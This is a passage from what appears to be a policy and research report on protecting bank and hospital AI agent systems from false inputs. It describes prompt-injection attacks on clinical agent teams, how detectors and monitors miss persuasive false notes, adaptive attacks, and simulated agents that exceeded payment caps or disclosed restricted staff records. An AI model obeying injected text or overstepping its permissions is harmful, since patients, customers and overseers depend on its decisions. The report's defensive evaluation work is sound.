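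How a firm selects cases for a second review matters more than adding a second signature. In the example of 100 drafts a day, suppose a second reviewer checks ten against their original sources and catches 80% of the corrupted drafts among them. If the firm chooses the ten at random, the overall catch rate rises from 50% to only 54%. If the ten include 60% of the corrupted drafts, for instance because the firm favours large orders that depend on a single outside source, the rate rises to 74%. These figures assume that the corrupted drafts the first reviewer misses are no harder to spot than the rest. Two reviewers who read the same summary would probably miss the same things.

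More time may make the errors caused by wrong advice smaller, but not less frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned correct judgments about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when people were rushed.

A firm could also plant one corrupted draft each day and block it from taking effect. The reviewer would then see about one corrupted draft in 100 instead of one in 5,000, and the firm would learn the real catch rate within months. None of the trials above tested this, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted drafts.

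### Oversight at machine speed

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, questioned whether people can keep up with agents and argued that firms probably can't rely on a person to check everything an agent does (Breeden, 2026). She was doubting approval of every action, not human oversight in general. That month, members of an industry group convened by the Bank and the FCA said that firms rely widely on human approval but that it may not be practical in all contexts (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). These are the members' views, not Bank policy.

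In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous systems could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The committee believes that systemically important functions still make only limited use of such agents.

At most firms in the Bank and FCA survey, people still make the decisions. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to make recommendations. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set limits and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned systems. By contrast, Robinhood already lets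 retail customers turn approval off.

In some markets, a serious objection to human approval is that it takes too long. The false AP post in 2013 moved share prices within three minutes, less time than the reviewer in the example has for one draft. Delay is a much weaker objection for loans and most treatments, which can usually wait an hour for a phone call, but the reviewers there have too many drafts to check.

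Human approval might reduce the danger of a crash even when nobody notices the false report. Customers who approved trades at different times of day would spread out the orders, much like the separate schedules that made crashes rarer in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. But their simulation didn't include human approval, and separate schedules stopped helping once there were enough agents.

Even when agents have to act faster than anyone can read, people can decide in advance what an agent may trade, how much it may spend and what should make it stop. Breeden suggests that markets may also need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. Someone setting these limits has time to consult colleagues and check the evidence, unlike a reviewer with 100 drafts to clear by evening.

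## Which technical safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Software can stop a corrupted input when it enters the system, when agents pass work to one another, or just before the system acts. Later safeguards usually depend less on recognising that the input is corrupted.

### Warnings, detectors and trained models

Sakib and colleagues tested seven existing defences against the eight attacks they had used on clinical teams, which were two commands and six persuasive notes. Three defences change the prompt. One warns the model that the record may contain text meant to alter its task, another repeats the task after the record, and the third puts markers around the record so that the model treats it as data.

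Another three look for injected text. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier, and DataSentinel is a language model trained for detection. The system gives no answer for any record that either one flags. PromptArmor uses a language model to find the injected text and then deletes it. The seventh, Meta-SecAlign, is a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads.

The table shows how often MDAgents' correct answers switched to the attacker's choice. The command and note columns are simple averages, and the last row shows the defence Sakib and colleagues propose.

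| Defence | Llama: commands | Llama: persuasive notes | Llama: accuracy without an attack | Qwen: all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% | 81.4% | 26.8% |
| Warning | 98% | 49% | 78.8% | 18.7% |
| Repeated task | 96% | 42% | 78.2% | 25.7% |
| Markers | 98% | 50% | 80.2% | 27.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 48% | 81.4% | 18.7% |
| DataSentinel | 14% | 45% | 81.4% | 18.3% |
| PromptArmor | 2% | 31% | 80.4% | 15.0% |
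| Meta-SecAlign | 74% | 48% | 61.9% | not tested |
| Findings check | 15% | 5% | 81.2% | 3.7% |

A warning cut the attack success rate by almost a third with Qwen but had no effect with Llama. PromptGuard 2 stopped every command but did not change the success rate of any of the six persuasive notes.

Detectors miss these notes because they look for signs of a command, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or adopt a new role. The note about the newborn exposed to HIV contains neither. It reports that specialists recommend reassurance, as specialists routinely do. The note is false because of the patient's condition, which a detector can't check by judging the wording alone. A detector strict enough to flag this note would also flag genuine consultation notes.

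PromptArmor worked much better against some false text than others. With Llama, it cut the success rate of a note in which a self-described specialist announced the "appropriate answer" from 36% to 1%. That phrase suits an exam question and would look odd in a patient's record. The expert-consensus note still worked 44% of the time, down from 53%. PromptArmor flagged none of the false text in MedMisBench or MPIB.

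These defences also have drawbacks. Meta-SecAlign lowered accuracy on clean records by almost 20 percentage points. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel withhold recommendations for records they flag, so an attacker who can't choose a patient's treatment could still block a recommendation by planting an obvious command. A hospital would need to send flagged records to a clinician.

### Provenance and a second source

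Provenance checks and corroboration, which requires an independent source to report the same thing, don't depend on spotting suspicious wording. None of the 15 papers on trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes both.

Genuine channels can carry false reports. Besides the Emulex release and the AP post, Wang and Saxena replayed a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a fake 2022 tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly. The four hoaxes arrived through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake accounts with verification badges. Wang and Saxena conclude that checking the source's label would probably have let all four through.

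Proof of identity can increase harm. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested general computer tasks in which one agent directs four helpers, one of them with a harmful goal. The directing agent sees a label for each helper, such as the model it supposedly runs on. When they added proof that the labels were genuine, harm rose in all three software environments, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1 on their scale. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, but final harm fell in only one of the three environments. They tested these defences with only one model, MiniMax-M3.

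Corroboration worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. With 400 agents, the false headline lowered the price by about 9.6% on average without safeguards and by 0.1% when agents waited for a second source. But the headline was designed to have no second source, and a real hoax may get one within minutes if another outlet copies it. When corroboration failed for a random half of the agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

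### Checking judgements against findings

The defence that Sakib and colleagues propose uses a distinction clinicians already make in their notes, between what the patient reported or the tests found and what the clinician concluded from it. It doesn't try to identify the attacker's text. It runs after the system has given its answer, which in the newborn's case is reassurance.

A small model first reads the record one sentence at a time and labels each one a finding or a judgement. Symptoms, test results and past treatments are findings. Diagnoses, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims are judgements, as is any sentence that mixes the two or is unclear. The model therefore labels the planted note a judgement, along with a true sentence saying that a detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk.

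A larger model then looks for any judgement that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If it finds none, the answer stands. Here the planted note supports reassurance, so the larger model runs again and tests every judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge. On this run it isn't shown the system's answer and is instructed to disregard who made each claim. The sentence about high risk passes but the planted note fails, so the software deletes the note and gives MDAgents the remaining record. MDAgents then recommends zidovudine.

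Across five combinations of system and model, this lowered attack success on the licensing-exam questions (MedQA) to 4–7% and changed accuracy on clean records by less than one percentage point. For MDAgents with Qwen, it also reduced attack success on MedMisBench from 26–36% to 4–5%. Many of the false sentences in MedMisBench are invented medical rules, which the model could reject only from its own knowledge. Asking it separately was usually enough for it to do so.

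The defence did less for the free-text answers in MPIB. The share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%.

Sorting the sentences first is essential. When Sakib and colleagues skipped that step, the model checked the planted note against a record that still contained it, so the note could be used as evidence for itself. The expert-consensus note then succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%.

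### What the findings check gets wrong

A check that removes unsupported judgements will also remove some correct ones. To measure this, Sakib and colleagues added true notes written in the same style as the false ones.

| Questions (MDAgents or single model, Qwen) | No note | True note | True note with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam, MDAgents | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest part of MedMisBench | 37% | 83% | 52% |

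In both rows the system kept only about a third of the benefit of the true note. In 92% of the cases where losing a true note led to a wrong answer, the system also got the question wrong without any note. The check therefore discards expert advice mostly when the model lacks the knowledge to confirm it, which is when a clinician's advice is worth most. Access to trusted medical references might reduce the loss, but Sakib and colleagues haven't tested that.

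Attackers who knew how the defence worked and targeted one of its steps succeeded in 3–14% of cases, compared with 19–52% without the defence. Attackers who saw each answer and could rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. Someone chatting with an AI medical assistant could work this way, but someone who forges a referral letter would rarely see the system's answer.

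The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records at October 2026 prices, plus the cost of answering again when it removes something. Exam cases are short, though, and the small model runs once per sentence. If the cost grew in proportion to length, checking a record 50 times as long would cost about 10 cents, which is still little for a treatment decision.

The defence's most serious gap is that it doesn't catch false findings. It accepts test results and medical history as given, so it would probably treat the scribe's false penicillin allergy as evidence. The same gap would limit its use in finance. An analyst's conclusion that a share will fall is a judgement, but a report that police have arrested the chief executive describes an event, which the check would leave in place even if the report were false. Fake breaking news of this kind was the most effective attack on a single trading agent.

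Judging by the table of defences, combining PromptGuard 2 with the findings check could also be useful. PromptGuard 2 stopped all the commands, while the findings check stopped most of the notes but let through 15% of the commands with Llama. If the effects simply added up, running both would halve the overall attack success rate against MDAgents with Llama, from 7.4% to about 3.7%. Sakib and colleagues did not test the two together.

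### Checks on other agents' work

A verifier can compare the final recommendation with a trusted guideline instead of with the patient's findings. Bashir and colleagues tested one against lying assistants. It blocked every attack, but it could check against the researchers' own reference answers.

In a hospital, a verifier would have to find the right guideline and decide whether it fits a patient with, say, kidney failure or two interacting diseases. It would also need a guideline library that attackers can't alter.

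In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) tested a check called IntegrityGuard on a simulated finance system. Seven specialist agents handled transfers and portfolio advice, and a final gate rejected a request if a required specialist objected. The gate's fixed rules relied on the specialists' reports, so they gave little protection when an attacker had altered those reports.

IntegrityGuard is a separate model that reads an agent's task, the data its tools returned and its final report. It blocks the report if the agent has switched to a different account, contradicted its own data or obeyed an injected instruction. The attack success rate here is the share of attack requests in which the manipulation took place and the system completed the task without blocking it. The comparison system, LlamaFirewall, is an existing guard against injected instructions.

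| What the attacker corrupted | Success: no defence | Success: LlamaFirewall | Success: IntegrityGuard | Legitimate requests stopped by IntegrityGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 58% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Several specialists together | 69% | 44% | 12% | 40% |
| Information the agents share | 71% | 50% | 5% | 33% |
| Memory, or an attack with a delayed trigger | 60% | 40% | 8% | 12% |

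The figures in the last column are hard to accept in a working bank. If one request in 1,000 were an attack on a single specialist, IntegrityGuard would stop about 326 legitimate requests in every 1,000 and prevent about one successful attack in every 3,000. The bank would therefore refuse roughly 1,000 legitimate customer requests for each attack prevented. IntegrityGuard also used 15–80% more tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost.

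The check worked best when it had something definite to compare. With the check in place, a falsified share price succeeded 6% of the time, down from 44%, but a falsely lowered risk rating still succeeded half the time, down from 88%. A rating is partly a matter of opinion, so it may not plainly contradict the data behind it. An agent that accurately summarised a false news story should pass the check, because its report would match what it had read.

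### Why asking more agents helps less than expected

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, requiring the directing agent to consult all four helpers made it less likely to adopt unsafe advice. It adopted such advice in 33.5% of the tasks where a helper gave it, compared with 63.8% when it could choose how many helpers to ask. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread through the system fell by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%.

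The extra helpers often supported the bad advice. Evidence for it appeared in 64.5% of tasks, up from 39.0%, while evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%. When one helper recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available 84% of the time but decided the outcome 25% of the time.

Corrections worked better when they came early, and when they came from a model in a different family. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the directing agent corrected its course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. The agent kept its preference for the risky answer 24.0% of the time when the correction came from a model in the same family, and 3.3% of the time when it came from one in another family.

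A compulsory check before each action had mixed results. In one environment it more than doubled the time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds, and left final harm almost unchanged. The tasks included installing software and cleaning up files, so the figures don't carry over to trading or medicine. But the results suggest that a check needs the power to stop an action.

### Limits and permissions outside the model

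A hard limit on order size works even when every agent believes the false report, but it has to cover the agents' combined orders. Five agents that may each buy $3,000 of a share can together buy $15,000 of it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company whose service agents could each compensate a customer up to a set amount. The combined payments exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs, with no attacker involved.

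Permissions have a similar weakness when one agent delegates work to another. In a second simulation, an agent with access to confidential staff records answered requests passed on by another agent. In 70 of 90 runs, it disclosed restricted information to someone not entitled to it. The agent never asked what the requester was allowed to see, although it could have, which suggests that an optional check is a poor substitute for a mandatory one.

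Ma and colleagues then repaired these workflows and ran each one 20 more times.

| Failure | Repair | Failures after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Payments together exceed the cap | One cap shared by all the agents | 0 of 20 |
| Restricted information reaches the wrong person | The requester's permissions travel with the request | 0 of 20 |
| A report blames the wrong company for a fault | A separate check of the evidence before the report becomes official | 0 of 20 |

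The second and third repairs still let the agents finish their tasks. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%. The researchers retested the repairs on only one model setup and did not test them against an attacker trying to get around them.

Wang and Saxena recommend the same approach for trading. Analyst agents that read outside text should not be able to trade, and an agent that can place orders should need two independent signals before placing a large or urgent one. Under these rules, a hijacked news analyst could still mislead other agents, but it couldn't place an order itself. The final check should also get prices and holdings directly from the broker. If it takes them from an agent's summary, it has the same weakness as Rahman and colleagues' gate.

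### What halts and limits did in the simulated market

Wang and Saxena tested two safeguards that act on prices and positions without calling a language model. An automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes when a one-minute price drop exceeded three standard deviations of the normal one-minute movement. Hard limits capped each holding at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position.

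The table gives the average largest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Market with no agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

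Requiring a second source did not help with the two large sales, because the agents were reacting to prices, not news. The hard limits acted too late to prevent every headline crash, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The halt helped in all three cases. Together, the halt and the hard limits also prevented every crash when the second-source check failed for half the agents.

In these tests, an agent that reached its loss limit stopped trading and kept its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced this rule with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells automatically, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks because each wave of sales triggered the next. A stop-loss that protects one investor can therefore be dangerous when hundreds of agents use the same one.

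A drawback of halts is that they also interrupt trading on quiet days. The agents' own trades triggered the halt 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek and 2.4 times with Gemini, or about 4 and 16 times in a US trading day. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 times an hour. The halt and limits together still kept each fall within 1.5 points of the level without agents.

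A halt is harder to design for a hospital than for trading, where the owner still has the shares after the agent stops. Stopping a prescribing agent may leave a patient without treatment, which is the harm the attacker caused the newborn. A clinical system therefore needs a clinician to take over, or a safe treatment to continue in the meantime.

### When the urgent news is true

Any filter that holds back false urgent news will delay true urgent news as well, because the two can look identical when they arrive. Suppose a report is true with probability $p$. If it is true, waiting for confirmation costs $W$. If it is false, acting on it at once costs $L$. On average, waiting is cheaper when

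$$pW < (1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{L}{L+W}$$

Suppose an investor has $10,000 in one company's shares, and the investor's agent reads that regulators are investigating the company. If the report is true, the shares fall another 4% while the agent waits to sell, which costs $400. If it is false, selling in the panic and buying back later costs $500. Waiting therefore costs less on average only if fewer than 56% of such reports are true. On a feed where 95% are true, waiting would cost an average of $380 per report, and selling at once would cost $25.

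Requiring an agent to confirm everything would therefore be expensive for an investor who relies on good sources. It makes more sense for anonymous posts, where $p$ is low. But an attacker can make $p$ much lower than its historical average on the day of an attack, and can choose a channel the agent trusts, as the Emulex hoaxer did.

Results from the simulated market are somewhat reassuring about halts. When the share really lost 8% of its value, the halt and hard limits together brought the price to within 0.1% of its new value. Without them, Wang and Saxena's agents sold so heavily that their owners ended 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the shares. But the test covered only a single fall to a known value. If details of a fraud kept emerging for days, an agent that had stopped trading would hold its shares throughout the fall unless its owner stepped in.

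In medicine, how much harm a delay can do depends on what the system does in the meantime. If a note says that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another antibiotic would work as well, the system can avoid penicillin while someone asks the patient, who stays protected if the allergy is real. If penicillin is clearly the best drug for a dangerous infection, someone needs to confirm or rule out the allergy within minutes.

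A trading agent can also sell half the holding at once and the rest after confirmation. In the example above, this would cost $200 if the report were true and $250 if it were false. On average, it can't beat the better of selling everything at once or waiting for confirmation, but it reduces the worst loss from $500 to $250, which may suit an owner who has no reliable estimate of $p$.

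## How could a bank or hospital show that its system is safe enough?

A safeguard that worked in one experiment may not work in another firm's system. A bank that buys a lending agent therefore needs evidence about that agent in the job the bank will give it. The bank can organise this evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

A safety argument starts with a claim that tests could disprove. For example, a bank might claim that when applications for loans of up to $20,000 include a forged payslip, its agent will wrongly approve fewer than one in 1,000. Evidence for this claim wouldn't cover mortgages, forged bank statements or another bank with different lending rules. The bank would also need to know how many forged payslips its loan officers miss now, since "safe enough" partly depends on what the agent replaces.

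A bank or hospital needs evidence about the whole system as well as each agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. They recommend combining evidence from sources such as simulations, records of real use and deliberate attempts to break the system, and expanding the system's use in stages so that the possible harm increases gradually. A lending agent could first assess old applications, then give advice that loan officers see only after deciding, and then approve small loans. The guidance focuses on unreliable agents rather than attackers, so a bank would also have to test the system against attacks at each stage.

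### Ten loans and three success rates

A bank can't simply take its failure rate from published research, because researchers count successful attacks in different ways. Wang and Saxena count any change from the clean decision. Na and colleagues count a change only when the system switches to the decision the attacker wanted, on days when the clean decision was different. Zhou and colleagues, in their test of false sentences in medical questions, count only questions that the model first answered correctly and then got wrong.

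Suppose a bank can grant a full loan of $20,000, grant a smaller one of $10,000, or refuse. An attacker who wants full loans adds false text to ten applications.

| Case | Right decision | Clean decision | Attacked decision | Any change | Change to target | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Smaller | Yes | No | Yes |
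| 3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | No | No | No |
| 4 | Smaller | Smaller | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Smaller | Smaller | Refuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Smaller | Refuse | Refuse | No | No | Left out |
| 7 | Full | Full | Smaller | Yes | Left out | Yes |
| 8 | Refuse | Full | Full | No | Left out | Left out |
| 9 | Smaller | Full | Smaller | Yes | Left out | Left out |
| 10 | Full | Full | Full | No | Left out | No |
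| Success rate | | | | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

In case 9 the false text happened to correct the agent's mistake, but the attack still counts as successful if any change counts. In case 7 an honest applicant lost half the loan, perhaps because the added text made the file look suspicious. Na and colleagues' rule excludes case 7 because the agent had already chosen the attacker's target.

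The agent granted four full loans without the attack and four with it, so a manager who watched only the number of full loans would miss the attack. Na and colleagues also compared results with and without an attack. In some of their Qwen3 teams, an attack meant to cause purchases made purchases less common.

In *HARP*, Rahman and colleagues count a manipulation as successful whenever the system lets it through. By that rule, all ten cases would count, for a success rate of 100%.

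A rate can also be based on very few cases. Na and colleagues' hijacked trader turned every eligible Microsoft decision into a purchase, but only three days were eligible. If a bank publishes the system's decision on clean inputs, its decision under attack and the correct decision for every case, readers can calculate any rate they need and see how many cases it is based on.

None of these rates measures harm. In cases 1, 2 and 4, the attack led the bank to lend $40,000 it should have kept, and in case 9 it saved the bank $10,000. In cases 5 and 7, it denied honest applicants $10,000 each. A bank could reasonably set separate limits for lost money and unfair refusals.

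A hospital can't add up its errors in dollars. It could have clinicians grade the severity of each wrong recommendation, but the three radiologists mentioned earlier barely agreed on such grades. So the hospital should set its grading rules before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to grade the system's failures leniently.

### Following an error from agent to agent

A test that records only the final decision can miss errors that a later step happened to catch. In one company workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated, a finance manager says in a meeting that he is inclined to support an 18% discount. The pricing committee hasn't approved it. A summary leaves out that fact, the customer database lists the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved.

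Ma and colleagues found 96 runs in which false information appeared at a handoff. In 60 of them, later steps stopped it from reaching the customer. A test of only the emails to customers would have missed those 60 errors, though a small change to the workflow might have let the false information through. None of these runs involved an attacker.

Teams of medical agents need the same step-by-step check, because a hospital that sees only the final answer can't tell whether it was based on evidence or on an agent's role. Zhu and colleagues audited such teams and found that they relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence in 35% of first attempts to combine the agents' views. By the third attempt, the figure was 69%, though those cases may have been harder.

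Rahman and colleagues tried to measure how far an error spreads. They ran each request twice from the same starting data, once clean and once with the attack, and scored how much each agent's output changed. Adding the scores for the attacked agents gives the local harm, $H_{\text{local}}$, and adding them for every agent gives the global harm, $H_{\text{global}}$. They call the ratio *harm amplification*:

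$$HA = \frac{H_{\text{global}}}{H_{\text{local}}}$$

They also gave each run an impact score from 0 to 1, based half on fixed rules (such as whether the transfer involved the right account) and half on language models' judgements. Clean runs averaged about 0.05. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and these are the results without any defence:

| What the attacker corrupted | Impact score | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
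|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several specialists together | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Information the agents share | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Memory, or an attack with a delayed trigger | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

Which attack is worst depends on the measure. Corrupting one specialist produced the most amplification, and corrupting shared information produced the highest success rate, 71%. Attacks through memory or a delayed trigger had the greatest impact. The delayed attacks stayed dormant for two requests and then acted on every third request, so a test that sent a single request to a fresh copy of the system would have missed them.

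Amplification is a poor measure of safety by itself. The attack on one specialist has the highest amplification ratio but the lowest global harm. Its ratio is high partly because only one agent's changes count as local, while changes in all the others count as spread. When the attacker corrupts several agents, more of the same damage counts as local and the ratio falls.

A defence can also lower the amplification ratio without reducing global harm. In the test with a falsified share price, adding the IntegrityGuard check cut amplification from 3.44 to 1.52, but only because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Global harm stayed at 0.55. The check also made the attack succeed far less often, which the global harm figure alone does not show.

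The scores may also include ordinary variation, because an agent that only rewords its report counts as having changed. Comparing two clean runs would show how large that effect is.

The language models that graded the runs judged that the final answer hid the manipulation 94–98% of the time. This may be the study's strongest argument for checking intermediate outputs.

### What 50 clean tests prove

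Suppose the bank runs 50 attacks on its lending agent and none succeeds. If each attack has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 tests, this gives 5.8%, so a bank that received 1,000 forged applications a year might still approve around 60 of them. For $n$ tests, the result is roughly $3/n$, so supporting a claim of fewer than one wrongful approval in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

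| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 17% given earlier for Ma and colleagues' 20 clean runs is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Repeating the same test doesn't help much. If the 50 tests consist of five forged payslips submitted ten times each, and the agent always reacts the same way to a given payslip, the bank has effectively run only five tests. The highest plausible failure rate is then 45%.

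The formula also assumes that attacks arrive at random, but an attacker looks for weak points. Suppose 2% of all possible forgeries would fool the agent. If the bank tested 50 randomly chosen forgeries, there would be a 36% chance that none would succeed, and the bank might conclude that its agent was safe. A forger who kept trying would need 50 attempts on average to find one that worked, and could then reuse it on every application with a success rate near 100% until the bank noticed.

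Published results suggest that adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than ordinary ones. Wang and Saxena's review of trading designs lists success rates of 10.7–29.6% for ordinary indirect injections against three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The adaptive attacks it lists succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The models and tests differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Rahman and colleagues didn't test adaptive attackers.

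A safety case therefore needs a search for weaknesses as well as a random sample. The bank could give skilled testers the agent's instructions and several weeks to defeat it, then report what they tried and how long each successful attack took. This would show how much effort an attacker might need, though it wouldn't produce a failure rate.

### Fifteen designs on paper, seven in code

Published designs come with little safety evidence that a developer could reuse. Wang and Saxena rated the 15 designs in their review on nine measures, four for coping with market stress and five for security. No design earned the highest rating on any stress measure, and 39 of the 60 stress ratings were the lowest possible.

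No paper combined a provenance check with a second source, and seven described no protection against false information. Six merged their evidence through methods such as voting, ranking or debate, and two used selected or simulated information. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, which matters when a single decision can take minutes. A low rating means the paper doesn't describe the safeguard, so a product based on the design could still have one.

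Wang and Saxena then checked the seven designs with published code, which gave 63 ratings to compare. The rating based on the code matched the one based on the paper in 39 cases, was better in 21 and was worse in three.

Ten of the 21 better ratings are less reassuring than they look. They concern tool misuse and the harm a compromised agent could do to others, and the code scored well on them only because it can't place orders until a developer connects it to a broker.

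All three worse ratings belong to QuantAgent, whose code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss described in its paper. Other systems include safeguards in their code but never run them. FinMem, for example, has a cautious mode that its published version doesn't use.

The code also had weaknesses that the papers didn't mention. Two releases can run programs written by the language model on the operator's computer without isolating them. Four save the agent's memory and reuse it without checking its contents, so one false entry could affect many later trades.

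Some of the code has changed since the papers came out. TradingAgents, for example, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, so a test of the version in the paper would give a bank little information about the one it would install today.

The code review also has limits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each release three times and gave the same rating each time in 56 of 63 cases. A separate reading of the code settled the other seven, but nobody ran the systems. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the papers as well, its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 53% of the judgements. A bank could use a model to find relevant code, but people should decide what the code shows.

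A hospital usually can't read the code of a product it buys, so it would have to ask the supplier for evidence and test the product from the outside.

### What the safety case would contain

The safety case should include a *threat model*, which sets out what an attacker knows, wants and can access. Without one, nobody can judge whether the tests cover the right attacks. The table gives examples for a lending agent and a system that recommends treatments.

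| Part | Lending agent | Treatment system |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Applicants can forge documents but can't alter the bank's own records | Notes, referral letters and retrieved guidelines may be false |
| Tests | Genuine and forged applications close to the lending limit | Records with true and false notes written in the same style |
| Harm | Bad loans and unfair refusals | Wrong treatments and missing ones |
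| Logs | The documents, the income extracted from them and the limit check | The record as it stood, the agents' reports and the clinician's changes |
| Reasons to retest | A new model, prompt, document reader or lending rule | A new model, prompt, guideline library or record system |

The tests need to use the version that will go live, with the same model, prompts, tools, permissions and human checks. They should also include genuine files, because a system that rejects every file would pass a test made up only of attacks.

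The logs should let an investigator replay a decision with the suspect text removed. They therefore need to include the exact input, every intermediate output and tool result, and the version of each model. A supplier may withdraw an old model, and investigators would then have to rely on the original outputs. A hospital's logs will also contain patients' data, so they need the same protection as patient records.

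Investigators also have to tie each finding to a logged step. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol audit 100 logged runs. When they required a structured report with citations, 80 of its 81 findings pointed to steps that a program could locate. When the same model wrote without a required format, only 42 of its 87 findings did.

A bank or hospital needs to test its system again after every model update, even if the new model is more capable. In Wang and Saxena's stock test, GPT-5 accepted false indicators that GPT-4o had rejected. No model was the safest in all five workflows that Ma and colleagues tested. For example, Grok 4.3 misreported the discount in one of 15 runs but disclosed restricted staff information in all nine runs of another workflow.

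The bank should repeat the whole set of tests after a repair, not just the one that failed. After Ma and colleagues repaired the compensation workflow, it stayed within its cap, but their auditing model flagged other problems in nine of the 20 new runs, and a later review confirmed eight of them.

A bank or hospital can then use incident reports to check the original claim against real use. If the lending agent approved fewer than one in 1,000 forged applications, the chance of three or more wrongful approvals among the first 500 forgeries would be at most about 1.4%. Three such loans would be a strong reason to suspend the agent. The bank can count only the forgeries that someone discovers, so it would also need to investigate a sample of approved loans. A hospital should count the wrong recommendations that clinicians caught, because a system can become less reliable for months before one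 of its errors reaches a patient.

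## What do financial regulators require?

Financial regulators mostly make rules for the firm that uses an agent, and few of those rules mention language models. The earlier order for $6,000 of a manufacturer's shares is a good test of these rules. A false headline about a new contract prompted the order, but the account can afford it, the price is normal, and the purchase only brings the holding up to its 10% cap. Nobody has broken into the broker's systems. A rule might stop this order, limit the loss or help someone find out what went wrong.

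The equivalent test for a lender uses the forged payslip that showed a $3,000 income as $4,000, which let the loan pass the bank's own 35% limit.

### What US brokers must check

The strictest controls on a US order come from the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010. It applies to the broker whose connection carries the order to an exchange. Before sending an order, the broker's software must check it against a credit or capital limit and reject it if it appears to be a duplicate or its price or size looks like an error. The broker must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 in the SEC's first case under the rule, after the malfunction described earlier.

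Once a developer connects one of the published trading designs to a US broker, these hard limits supply some of what the design lacks. But the $6,000 order passes every check, because the account has enough money for it and it isn't an obvious typing mistake. The rule also doesn't enforce the owner's 10% cap. If that cap exists only in the agent's prompt, a more persuasive headline could lead to a much larger order, up to whatever the account can pay for.

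FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires each broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026, applies this duty to AI but adds no new requirements. It suggests that brokers store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and decide where a person should review an agent's work. Stored prompts would let an investigator find the false headline, but storing them is optional and would help only if the broker ran the agent. When a customer connects an outside agent, as Robinhood allows, the headline may never pass through the broker's systems, so the broker could have a full record of the order without any record of the reason for it.

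The customer's legal protection is also uncertain. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. If the customer's own agent picked the shares, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation. That argument would be harder to make if the broker supplied the agent.

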